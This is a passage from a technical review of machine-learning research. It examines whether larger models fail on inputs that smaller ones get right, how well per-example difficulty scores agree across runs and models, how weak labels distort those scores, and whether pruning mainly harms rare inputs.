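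In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images. For every pair of models within a family and every category of question, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. One such category was visual jigsaws. In the Qwen3-VL family, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 45 jigsaws that a model with 30 billion failed, and the larger model solved 9 that the smaller one failed.

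This evidence is in one way better than a list of single items, because a gap of 45 to 9 is hard to attribute to a few unlucky answers. Thirteen categories, many involving spatial reasoning across several images, showed the effect in at least three of the four families, so part of the pattern can be interpreted, unlike in the BERT experiments. However, each model answered each question only once, and a single training run could be poor at a whole category by chance. Models in the same family can also differ in training data and in the component that processes images. Saxena and colleagues do not attribute the losses to size alone.

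They also checked whether the larger model's errors were real. Three of them reviewed 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong, and by majority vote judged 84.3% to be genuine errors by the larger model. The other 15.7% had bad or ambiguous labels. When both models were asked to reason step by step, the larger model correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller one had got right before, but about a quarter of the 375 cases persisted.

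The effect mostly disappears between the smallest and largest models of a family, where the smaller one was ahead in only 9 of 666 comparisons. This can be consistent with the finding that BERT's losses grow with the difference in size, because Saxena and colleagues count only categories in which the smaller model has a net lead. A much larger model can lead in almost every category and still fail individual questions that the small one answers. Weak supervision usually involves a large difference in ability, so the larger model should rarely lose whole categories, but how many individual questions it would lose is unknown.

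Noise may also explain an apparent conflict with research on model updates. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that the smaller the improvement from an old model to a new one, the more often the new one fails where the old one succeeded. Those are raw counts, and two models of nearly equal accuracy will each succeed by chance on many inputs where the other fails, as the two BASE models did.

### Why a better model might do worse

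Sometimes a larger model fails on an input that a smaller model gets right because the larger model attempts more. *RouteLMT* (2026) compares a small and a large translation model on a headline containing the abbreviation "WA". The small model left the abbreviation unchanged, while the large model wrongly expanded it to "Western Australia". Based on cases like this, the paper suggests that many of the large model's worst failures are rare slips unrelated to what makes a sentence hard for the small model. However, a few illustrative cases cannot show how common such failures are.

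A model can also become more likely to choose a wrong answer as it learns more about language. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given its expected value. In the test questions, good bets lose and bad bets win, and the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. Accuracy starts at about chance and falls below it as training compute grows. Because the test was deliberately constructed, it is better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they occur in ordinary data.

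Such a decline may reverse as models grow further. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups test questions by difficulty and finds that performance on hard ones first falls as models grow and then rises. In one example, small models overlook the word "doesn't" in a question and confidently choose a wrong answer. Whether a larger model does worse on such a question depends on which two sizes are compared. Saxena and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose and fell with size, rather than declining steadily, in 87% of the family and category combinations that contained a reversal.

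Small and large models can fail on the same input for different reasons. In *Stands to Reason* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise idioms, small models often fail because they do not know the expression. Larger models usually know it, and their accuracy depends mainly on their reasoning. Both could still get the same sentence wrong, which an error count would record as agreement.

### Finding these inputs in advance

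Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether one can predict which questions a model answers correctly but its successor, of roughly equal size, gets wrong. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, names the howler monkey. Across six benchmarks, low confidence or high difficulty for the old model explained only part of such losses, and less on harder tasks. The study did not compare small and large models, so it is indirect evidence, but it makes it less likely that a large model's new failures are simply the inputs a small model got right with the least confidence.

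Research on *routing*, which means choosing one of several language models for each query, has the same problem. Researchers often compare a router with an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with a correct answer if there is one. The gap between the oracle and the best single model can overstate how often models succeed on different inputs because, as *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) points out, an oracle built from one answer per model and query also gets credit for lucky answers. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) tests for this by reshuffling stored answers among the models, much as Zhong and colleagues mixed their model sizes. Chance reproduced much of the apparent gap for models with light additional training, but stronger training on different datasets did create real specialists.

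When models differ, they differ mostly on hard inputs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) cites a finding that the hardest 11–35% of queries account for 70–91% of the gap between routers and the oracle. This fits what Meding and colleagues found for images of medium difficulty. It also means that knowing an input is hard is not enough to predict which model will get it wrong. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods and finds that they learn which models are good in general but are poor at predicting which will succeed on a particular hard query.

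## Do difficulty scores from one model hold for another?

A difficulty score usually comes from one model or several copies of it. Weak supervision involves two other models, the weak one that supplies the labels and the strong one that trains on them, so the score is useful only if it depends more on the input than on the model that produced it. It largely does, since scores agree well between training runs and between similar models. Agreement is weaker on which inputs are hardest, and few comparisons pair a weak model with a much stronger one.

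### Data maps step by step

On the data maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues, confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation of the gold label's probability during training. Let $p_{i,e}$ be the probability that the model gives to example $i$'s gold label after epoch $e$, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Over $E$ epochs, the confidence $\mu_i$ and the variability $\sigma_i$ are

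$$\mu_i = \frac{p_{i,1} + \dots + p_{i,E}}{E}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{(p_{i,1} - \mu_i)^2 + \dots + (p_{i,E} - \mu_i)^2}{E}}.$$

Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the gold label, even if it assigns a higher probability to another label. A model that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95 every time therefore has low confidence on that example.

Here are three hypothetical film reviews over five epochs.

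| Review | Probability of the gold label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.956 | 0.030 | Easy to learn |
| B | 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.258 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.024 | Hard to learn |

The regions have no fixed borders. To compare them, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked all examples by each measure and took the top third, so B counts as ambiguous only if most other reviews vary less. Confidence also limits variability. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, variability cannot exceed $\sqrt{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}$, which is 0.50 at B's confidence but only 0.21 at A's. High variability is therefore possible mainly at middling confidence.

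The researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on WinoGrande with five random seeds. On average, both measures correlated at 0.75 or more between runs. If each score is a stable part plus noise specific to the run, a correlation of 0.75 means about a quarter of the variation in scores is noise.

They then compared the map with human judgement on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, using development set examples that five people had each labeled. For each annotator, they checked whether the label matched the majority of the other four. People mostly agreed where the model's confidence was high and often disagreed where it was low. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. Low confidence is thus a better sign of human disagreement than high variability, even though the high-variability region is the one called "ambiguous". The comparison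 misses the most disputed examples because the development set leaves out those without a majority label.

Wrong gold labels also lower confidence. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples and retrained the model, its confidence on those examples fell. They trained a simple classifier to detect flipped examples from confidence alone, then ran it on the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

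The samples are small. The paper describes 50 examples from each group, but the flagged group in WinoGrande has only 31. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples really are mislabeled or ambiguous, the method misses about 5,000 problem examples and catches about 20. Very low confidence is a good reason to check a gold label, but higher confidence doesn't prove that the label is right.

Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps from weaker models, including one of WinoGrande with BERT-large and several of SNLI, one of them from a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The same regions appeared, though less distinctly. They do not count how many examples changed region, so the similarity between two maps is weak evidence that the same examples are hard for both models.

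### Four other scores

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count *forgetting events*, in which a network classifies an example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. If only a probability above 0.5 counts as correct, review A has no forgetting events and review B has two, after epochs 2 and 4. The network never learns review C, and Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if they had infinitely many forgetting events.

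The error-norm score, or EL2N, measures how far a network's predictions are from the gold label early in training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(\mathbf{w}_t, x) - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p(\mathbf{w}_t, x)$ is the list of class probabilities at time $t$, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the gold class and 0 for every other class. The expectation is an average over training runs. With two classes, the score from a single run is $\sqrt{2}$ times the probability of the wrong class. After the first epoch it is 0.14 for A, 1.13 for B and 1.34 for C, so an early score barely separates the review that the model half learns from the one it never learns.

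*Pointwise V-information*, or PVI, measures how much an input helps a given type of model predict the gold label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one copy of a model on the normal inputs and another on empty ones. The copy with empty inputs can learn only how common each label is. For an input $x$ with gold label $y$,

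$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y),$$

where $g$ is the copy with empty inputs and $g'$ the normal one. If two labels are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. A model that gives the gold label a probability of 0.98, as for A after the last epoch, produces a PVI of 0.97 bits. At 0.12, as for C, the PVI is −2.06 bits, and guessing from the label frequencies would have been better than reading the review.

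Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, compute *prediction depth* from a network's internal representations. At several layers, they find the 30 training examples whose representations are closest to the input's and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where this class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. Unlike the other scores, it uses the network's own prediction instead of the input's gold label, although the training examples still need labels.

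### Agreement between training runs

Toneva and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. The number of forgetting events per example correlated at 0.892 between single runs and at 0.976 between totals from two sets of five runs. Independent noise between runs would produce this increase, since the standard formula for averaging five noisy measurements, $5r/(1+4r)$, turns 0.892 into 0.976. By the same formula, averaging five runs would raise the WinoGrande correlation from 0.75 to about 0.94.

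Even so, the ranks of individual examples can be unstable. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, scored the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with 40 runs of a 20-layer ResNet. They ranked the images by each difficulty score, averaged over five runs, and compared the ranking with one from five other runs. Depending on the score, the median change in rank was 3–10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places. When they divided the images into an easy and a hard half, 5–20% changed halves. Scores for hard images generally varied more between runs than scores for easy ones.

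This instability matters more for choosing which inputs to send to an expert for relabelling than for comparing average error rates on large groups of easy and hard inputs. Even so, inputs placed in the wrong group will make the difference between those rates look smaller than it is.

### Agreement between different scores

Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over runs and found rank correlations above 0.6 between every pair of scores in their main comparison. That comparison included forgetting events and EL2N but not PVI or prediction depth. A single component that weighted every score nearly equally accounted for about 85% of the variation, and they interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

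Some of that agreement arises because several of the scores, such as average loss and average accuracy, are calculated from the same output probabilities. In a two-class task, EL2N at a given epoch is a rescaled version of the probability that goes into a data map's confidence. So agreement between two such scores is not independent evidence that an input is hard.

The scores also describe examples that the network trains on, whereas a weak model usually labels inputs it did not train on. Swayamdipta and colleagues provide a hint of how much this might matter. They also computed confidence and variability on WinoGrande's development set from repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. These scores correlated with the data map's scores at only 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability. The model behind the data map had trained on those examples and the other had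 not, so the low correlations could reflect the training data, the method, or both.

### Agreement between architectures

How well PVI scores agree between models depends on the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four language models of similar size, including BERT-base and a small GPT-2. On SNLI, scores from different models correlated above 0.80, while scores from four BERT runs with different seeds correlated above 0.85. Changing the model therefore made little more difference than changing the seed. On CoLA, where a model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, correlations between models were only 0.40–0.65. The researchers attribute this to noisier scores, because CoLA contains little information that these models can use. They compared seeds on SNLI, so the comparison does not show how much of the disagreement on CoLA is noise.

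Two models' difficulty scores can have a correlation of 0.80 even when many of the hardest inputs for one model are not among the hardest for the other. If the scores are normally distributed, about 56% of the hardest tenth for one model will also be in the hardest tenth for the other, compared with 10% by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, the overlap is about a third. These figures are only a rough guide because real scores are often skewed.

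Difficulty scores agree more between models with similar designs than between models with dissimilar ones. Baldock and colleagues found that the prediction depths of ResNet18 and VGG16, which both use convolutions, were more strongly correlated than those of VGG16 and a plain network without convolutions. Hacohen and colleagues' AdaBoost result is a more extreme example of this pattern.

Toneva and colleagues come closest to comparing a weak model with a strong one. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by difficulty using a small network with only two convolutional layers, and tested how well this ranking identified the images that ResNet18 learned and never forgot. Agreement was reasonably strong, but the test concerned images that were easy for ResNet18, so it provides little evidence about whether the same images are hard for both networks.

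Paul and colleagues call the EL2N ranking a property of the dataset rather than of a particular network. They show that scores from one architecture can be used to remove low-scoring examples from another architecture's training data. This requires only that roughly the same examples be dispensable for both architectures, so it does not establish that both would rank the remaining examples alike. Scores averaged over several networks also worked better than scores from a single network.

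Kwok and colleagues tested the claim example by example. They trained 20 copies each of several ResNet and VGG networks that differed in width and depth, and compared each image's average score between pairs of designs. Many images had significantly different scores. For most types of score, a simple classifier could tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error using only the eight images whose scores were most sensitive to the design. These images looked harder than the least sensitive ones. The researchers conclude that most examples have scores that depend on the model.

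With 20 runs per design, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so this result is compatible with a high overall correlation. Network size explained little. Pairs of networks that differed more in size had somewhat more significant differences, but so did many pairs of similar size. For weak supervision, this suggests that a small model of the same design as the strong model may better indicate which inputs are difficult for the strong model than a model of another design that is as large as the strong model, although the experiment did not test this directly.

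### Pooling thousands of models

Averaging over many different models reduces the influence of each one. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to score exams, does this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied its simplest version, the Rasch model, to language models:

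$$P(r_{ij} = 1 \mid \theta_j, \beta_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. For a model with ability 3, the chances are 95% and 73%.

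Kordi and colleagues used answers from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), ARC (school science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). When they refitted the formula using random subsets as small as a quarter of the models, the difficulty rankings correlated with the originals at 0.998 or more.

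That stability does not show that the same questions are hard for weak and strong models, because the Rasch model assumes they are. In its formula, greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, and the order of difficulty is the same for all models. The formula therefore cannot represent the inputs on which larger BERT models did worse in Zhong and colleagues' study. If every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks questions by how many models got them right. A random quarter of the models still includes over a thousand, with much the same mix of weak and strong ones, so it should give nearly the same ranking. Fitting the Rasch model separately to the weakest and strongest models would be a more relevant test.

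The researchers also tried more complex versions of the formula, some of which let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. These versions often gave unstable or odd results. One placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

Better evidence comes from models outside the original data. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty and tested two newer Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Accuracy fell consistently as the groups became harder. Pooled scores can therefore predict in which groups a new model will make more errors, though this result does not show whether they predict errors on individual questions.

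The main experiment fine-tuned seven models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group of questions at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. This suggests the groups differ in ways that affect learning. But some training sets were tiny. A tenth of ARC is only 117 questions, and training on it produced almost no gain at any difficulty, so too little data may explain some of the failures.

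### Model difficulty and human ratings

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with school grade, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of questions and answers. Most correlations were weak. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither pattern held across datasets. Reasoning steps correlated at −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and answer length at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. One question in the hardest tenth of ARC is meant for third-graders. It asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

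This seems to contradict the link between human agreement and data-map confidence on SNLI. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that SNLI examples with more annotator agreement had higher PVI on average. The difference probably lies in what each study counts as human difficulty. Annotator agreement depends on how people answered each example, whereas school grade reflects when pupils learn a topic, and answer length is not a judgement of difficulty. Annotator disputes can also produce a doubtful gold label, which lowers a model's score even if the text is easy to understand. So these results do not show whether models and people make errors on the same questions. Testing that would require people's answers to those questions.

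Wrong gold labels explain little of the difficulty on GSM8K. Kordi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tenth of its questions and found five mislabeled, or less than 4%. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that every classifier got wrong were mislabeled. Because these rates differ so much, the hard examples need to be checked separately for each dataset.

### The trap with weak labels

Confidence, variability, forgetting events, EL2N and PVI all compare a model's output with the gold label, and item response theory needs the gold label to mark answers right or wrong. When only weak labels are available, using them instead can make the hardest inputs score as the easiest, because some of the weak labels are wrong.

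If the weak label for review C is wrong, its probability is 1 minus that of the gold label, since there are only two classes. Over the five epochs, it is 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88.

| Score for review C | Using the gold label | Using the wrong weak label |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Variability | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Forgetting events | Never learned | Learned at once, never forgotten |
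| EL2N after epoch 5 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| PVI from the last probability | −2.06 bits | 0.82 bits |

The review moves from the hard-to-learn region to the easy-to-learn region even though the model's predictions have not changed. In practice, training on the weak labels would also change the predictions, and if many similar reviews had the same wrong label, the model would probably become even more certain of that label.

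Experiments with random label errors can overstate how well difficulty scores identify a weak model's errors. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the most-forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and the model later forgot every changed image it had learned. Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise found lower model confidence on examples whose labels they had flipped. A random error is hard to learn because the labels of similar examples contradict it. But a weak model's errors may follow a rule. If it labels every review that mentions a thin plot and old jokes as negative, those labels are consistent with each other, and a student model can learn the rule as easily as a correct one.

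Prediction depth can be computed without an input's label, but an input with a low depth can still be misclassified. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different parts of CIFAR-10 and looked at their predictions for images left out of training. Predictions with a low depth were more often correct on average, but for some images the networks consistently settled early on the same wrong class. These networks had trained on the dataset's ordinary labels, so such errors can occur even without weak labels.

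A difficulty score built from the weak labels also cannot fairly test where those labels are wrong. The weak model mislabels 106 of the thousand reviews. Suppose a second model trains on the weak labels and reproduces 60 of these errors. If hard reviews are defined as those where the second model has low confidence in the weak label, these 60 look easy, and the hard group can contain at most the other 46 errors. The comparison would mostly show where the two models disagree, and it could make the errors seem spread over easy inputs when they fall on inputs that are hard for both models.

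A fair test therefore needs difficulty scores from other models and gold labels for at least a sample of the inputs. The gold labels on the hardest inputs also need checking. A wrong gold label makes an input look hard and marks a correct weak label as an error, so a few hundred wrong gold labels can make a weak model's errors appear to concentrate on hard inputs when the annotators made the mistakes.

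## Do smaller models lose accuracy mainly on rare and atypical inputs?

Models of different sizes often differ in other ways, such as their design or training data. Compressing a network reduces its capacity while leaving these unchanged. *Pruning* sets some of its weights, usually the smallest, to zero, and *quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. If compressed networks lose accuracy mainly on rare or atypical inputs, small weak models probably make many of their extra errors on such inputs too.

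The answer can depend on how one measures the loss. In the example of the thousand reviews, the weak model makes 57 more errors than the strong one, 30 of them on the 100 hard reviews and 27 on the 900 easy ones. Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points on the hard reviews and by 3 on the easy ones. But the error rate quadruples on the easy reviews, from 1% to 4%, and less than doubles on the hard ones, from 40% to 70%.

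### Which images pruning affects

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They flagged an image if the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned networks. The rule does not use the gold label, so a flagged image may be one that pruning made the networks get right. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

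| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images flagged | Unpruned accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 26.21% |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 28.74% |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 32.06% |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 39.81% |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 | – |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 | – |

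At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by about 4 points and the researchers flagged 10.27% of the test images. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. With their significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would qualify by chance, so the 68 classes affected at 30% pruning are little evidence of a real effect. The 637 affected at 90% are far too many to attribute to chance. Among affected classes, the average loss in accuracy was much larger than the average gain.

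Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning, but they compare quantised networks with pruned ones that lost far more accuracy. The 8-bit fixed-point networks and the 30% pruned networks both had 76.46% accuracy, yet quantisation affected more classes (119 versus 68) and produced more flagged images.

To find out what the flagged images have in common, the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which were flagged.

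| Property of the image | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a fine-grained distinction | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Shows several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Wrong or inadequate gold label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Flagged images were more often hard to classify for reasons that people can recognise, though corrupted images were no more common among them. The largest difference was in how often participants called an image a fine-grained case, and the question they were asked may partly explain it. Participants judged whether three labels were very close in meaning. These may have been the gold label and the two groups' usual predictions, which the paper prints under its sample images. If so, at least two of the three labels were identical for every unflagged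 image, and often all three were, so participants may have had little reason to call such an image fine-grained.

### Disagreement selects uncertain images

The unpruned network was right on 76.75% of all images but only 39.81% of those flagged at 90% pruning. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that pruning mainly affects images that are already hard. However, the flagging rule would pick out hard images even if pruning had no effect.

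Suppose the networks split evenly between "rock crab" and "fiddler crab" on one image, while 90% of them choose "canoe" on another. The most common answers of two random groups of 30 networks will differ about half the time on the first image and almost never on the second. The rule therefore tends to select images on which the networks were undecided from the start, and accuracy on such images is bound to be low.

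Two results fit this explanation. Unpruned networks were least accurate on flagged images at the lightest pruning level tested, 10%, where they scored 26.14%. Such light pruning changes a network very little, so the flags fall mostly on images whose predictions could easily have gone either way. The networks also classified people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, as blond or not. Accuracy on the flagged photographs stayed between 49% and 53% at every pruning level from 30% to 90%, about the same as random guessing.

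A fair control would be to train 60 unpruned networks, divide them at random into two groups of 30 and apply the same rule. Only differences between the images flagged in this comparison and those flagged after pruning could then be attributed to pruning. Zhong and colleagues' mixed groups of BERT models serve the same purpose. The 16-bit networks are a rough substitute, since they lost only 0.03 points of accuracy but still produced 2,019 flags. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each compression method, so most of those flags probably come from differences between training runs. If so, perhaps 3,000 of the 5,136 flags at 90% pruning result from the pruning itself.

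Even this control would leave the hard group defined by the networks under comparison, whereas a stricter test would fix the group beforehand.

The published figures limit how much of the accuracy loss can come from the flagged images. These images make up about 10% of the test set, and the unpruned network was right on about 40% of them, so losses on them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 4 points. The total loss was also about 4 points, so the flagged images could account for all of it only if the pruned networks got practically every one of them wrong. That is unlikely, since some changed answers must be corrections. If the pruned networks were right on 20% of the flagged images, about half of the loss would fall on the other 90% of the test set. Accuracy would still drop by 20 points on the flagged images and only about 2 on the rest.

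Hooker and colleagues also tested pruned and unpruned networks on images altered by software to add noise, blur, fog and other effects. Grouping images by alteration does not depend on the networks' predictions, so this comparison is fairer. The researchers measured each loss as a share of the unpruned networks' accuracy and concluded that pruning greatly increases sensitivity to such alterations. In percentage points, the losses look much more even. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points on nine of the 12 alterations listed in the paper, compared with 4.1 on ordinary images. It fell by 13 to 17 points on the other three, which were all kinds of random noise. The networks did not lose more accuracy simply because the images were harder, since pruning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points both on brightness changes, which were the easiest for the unpruned networks (69% accuracy), and on zoom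 blur, which was the hardest (37%).

Losses were also fairly even on CIFAR-10, where 90% pruning reduced accuracy from 94.53% to 94.14% and significantly affected two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for such a simple task.

### The long-tail account of memorisation

Theory gives a reason to expect a small model to struggle with rare inputs. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of a few common subtypes and many rare ones. A class of bird photographs, for example, contains many species seen from many angles. In such a long-tailed distribution, many subtypes will appear only once in the training data.

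If the training set contains only one positive review in Glaswegian dialect, the other reviews may not be enough for a model to predict its label, so the model can only memorise it. Memorising the label helps if similar reviews turn up later, but is useless if the review was a one-off. A single example isn't enough to determine which is the case, so the model does best by memorising the labels of both kinds of example, and sometimes even wrong labels.

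Feldman measures how strongly a training method memorises example $i$ by the difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i).$$

Here $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the chance that a model trained on the full dataset gives the example its training label, and $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the chance that a model trained without the example does so. If the Glasgow review is labelled correctly by 95% of models that trained on it and 15% of models that did not, its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. A typical review scores near zero because the model would label it correctly even without training on it.

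Feldman then calculates how much accuracy a model loses if it cannot memorise. In one case, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes. The subtypes' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only example of their subtype. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

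He also considers two groups with 5,000 subtypes each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. He caps every memorisation score at 0.5, as a simplified stand-in for compression or privacy protections. The cap adds about 1.5 points to the larger group's minimum error of 1.8%, and about 3.5 points to the smaller group's 11.3%. The smaller group therefore loses more than twice as much in percentage points. As with the easy reviews, the comparison reverses in relative terms, because the larger group's error rate nearly doubles while the smaller group's rises by about a third.

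These calculations assume that one subtype's label gives no information about another's. But a network that has seen many songbirds may recognise a rare songbird without memorising it, so limiting memorisation would reduce accuracy less. The cap also limits memorisation equally for every example, which a small network might not do.

### Measuring what networks memorise

Computing the memorisation score exactly would require retraining a network many times for every training example, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it by training 2,000 copies of ResNet-50 on random 70% samples of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the copies trained on it with the copies that were not. About 32% of the images had a score of 0.3 or more. Removing these images from the training set reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number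 of random images reduced it by 2.6.

The researchers then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image made a network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect this large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike, as the theory predicts.

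Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained new networks. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some pairs exaggerate the benefit because they contain near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% had influence scores below the level at which this was typical.

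This is good evidence that single rare examples matter, but only indirect evidence about small models, because Feldman and Zhang removed data and did not shrink the network. They infer the effect of compression from their results. The effect on ImageNet is also limited. A small network that gained nothing from any of the 1,641 pairs would lose at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy as a result, although this estimate leaves out many weaker influences below the researchers' threshold.

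*Captured by Captions* (2025) found only a small difference in memorisation between a large and a smaller version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. On a memorisation score adapted to image-caption pairs, the large version averaged 0.457 and the smaller one 0.438. These averages cover all the training data, so the gap could be larger on rare examples. Larger models may also use some of their capacity to memorise mistakes, since examples with wrong captions had an average score of 0.586 in a separate experiment.

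### Rare diseases in pruned networks

In medical image collections, researchers can identify rare diseases by counting how often each one appears, without relying on any model's errors. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on each of two collections of chest X-rays and then pruned them. Average performance did not fall significantly until they had removed 60–65% of the weights. Scores usually fell earlier for rare diseases. The correlation between a disease's frequency and the pruning level at which its score first dropped by a fifth was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. At 95% pruning, rarer diseases had also lost a larger share of their original score, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

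Part of this pattern may come from the measure. The researchers scored each disease by *average precision*, which summarises how well a network ranks images with the disease above those without it. A random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the disease. If 40% of images have a disease, a network that has learned nothing still scores about 0.4, so a score of 0.7 can lose at most about 43% of its value, whereas a disease found in one image in 400 can lose almost all of its score. When pruning is so heavy that the network is close to guessing, rare diseases will therefore show larger relative losses whether or not pruning affects them differently. Subtracting the score of a random ranking before comparing diseases would remove this advantage for common ones.

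Holste and colleagues also flagged the 5% of images on which pruned and unpruned predictions differed most. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these images as in the rest. Six radiologists rated 240 images and judged the flagged ones slightly harder to diagnose, but the difference was not statistically significant. They fully agreed with the given label on 55% of the flagged images and 57.5% of the others. Diseases that often occur together tended to lose accuracy at similar levels of pruning even if one was much rarer, so rarity was not the only influence on the losses.

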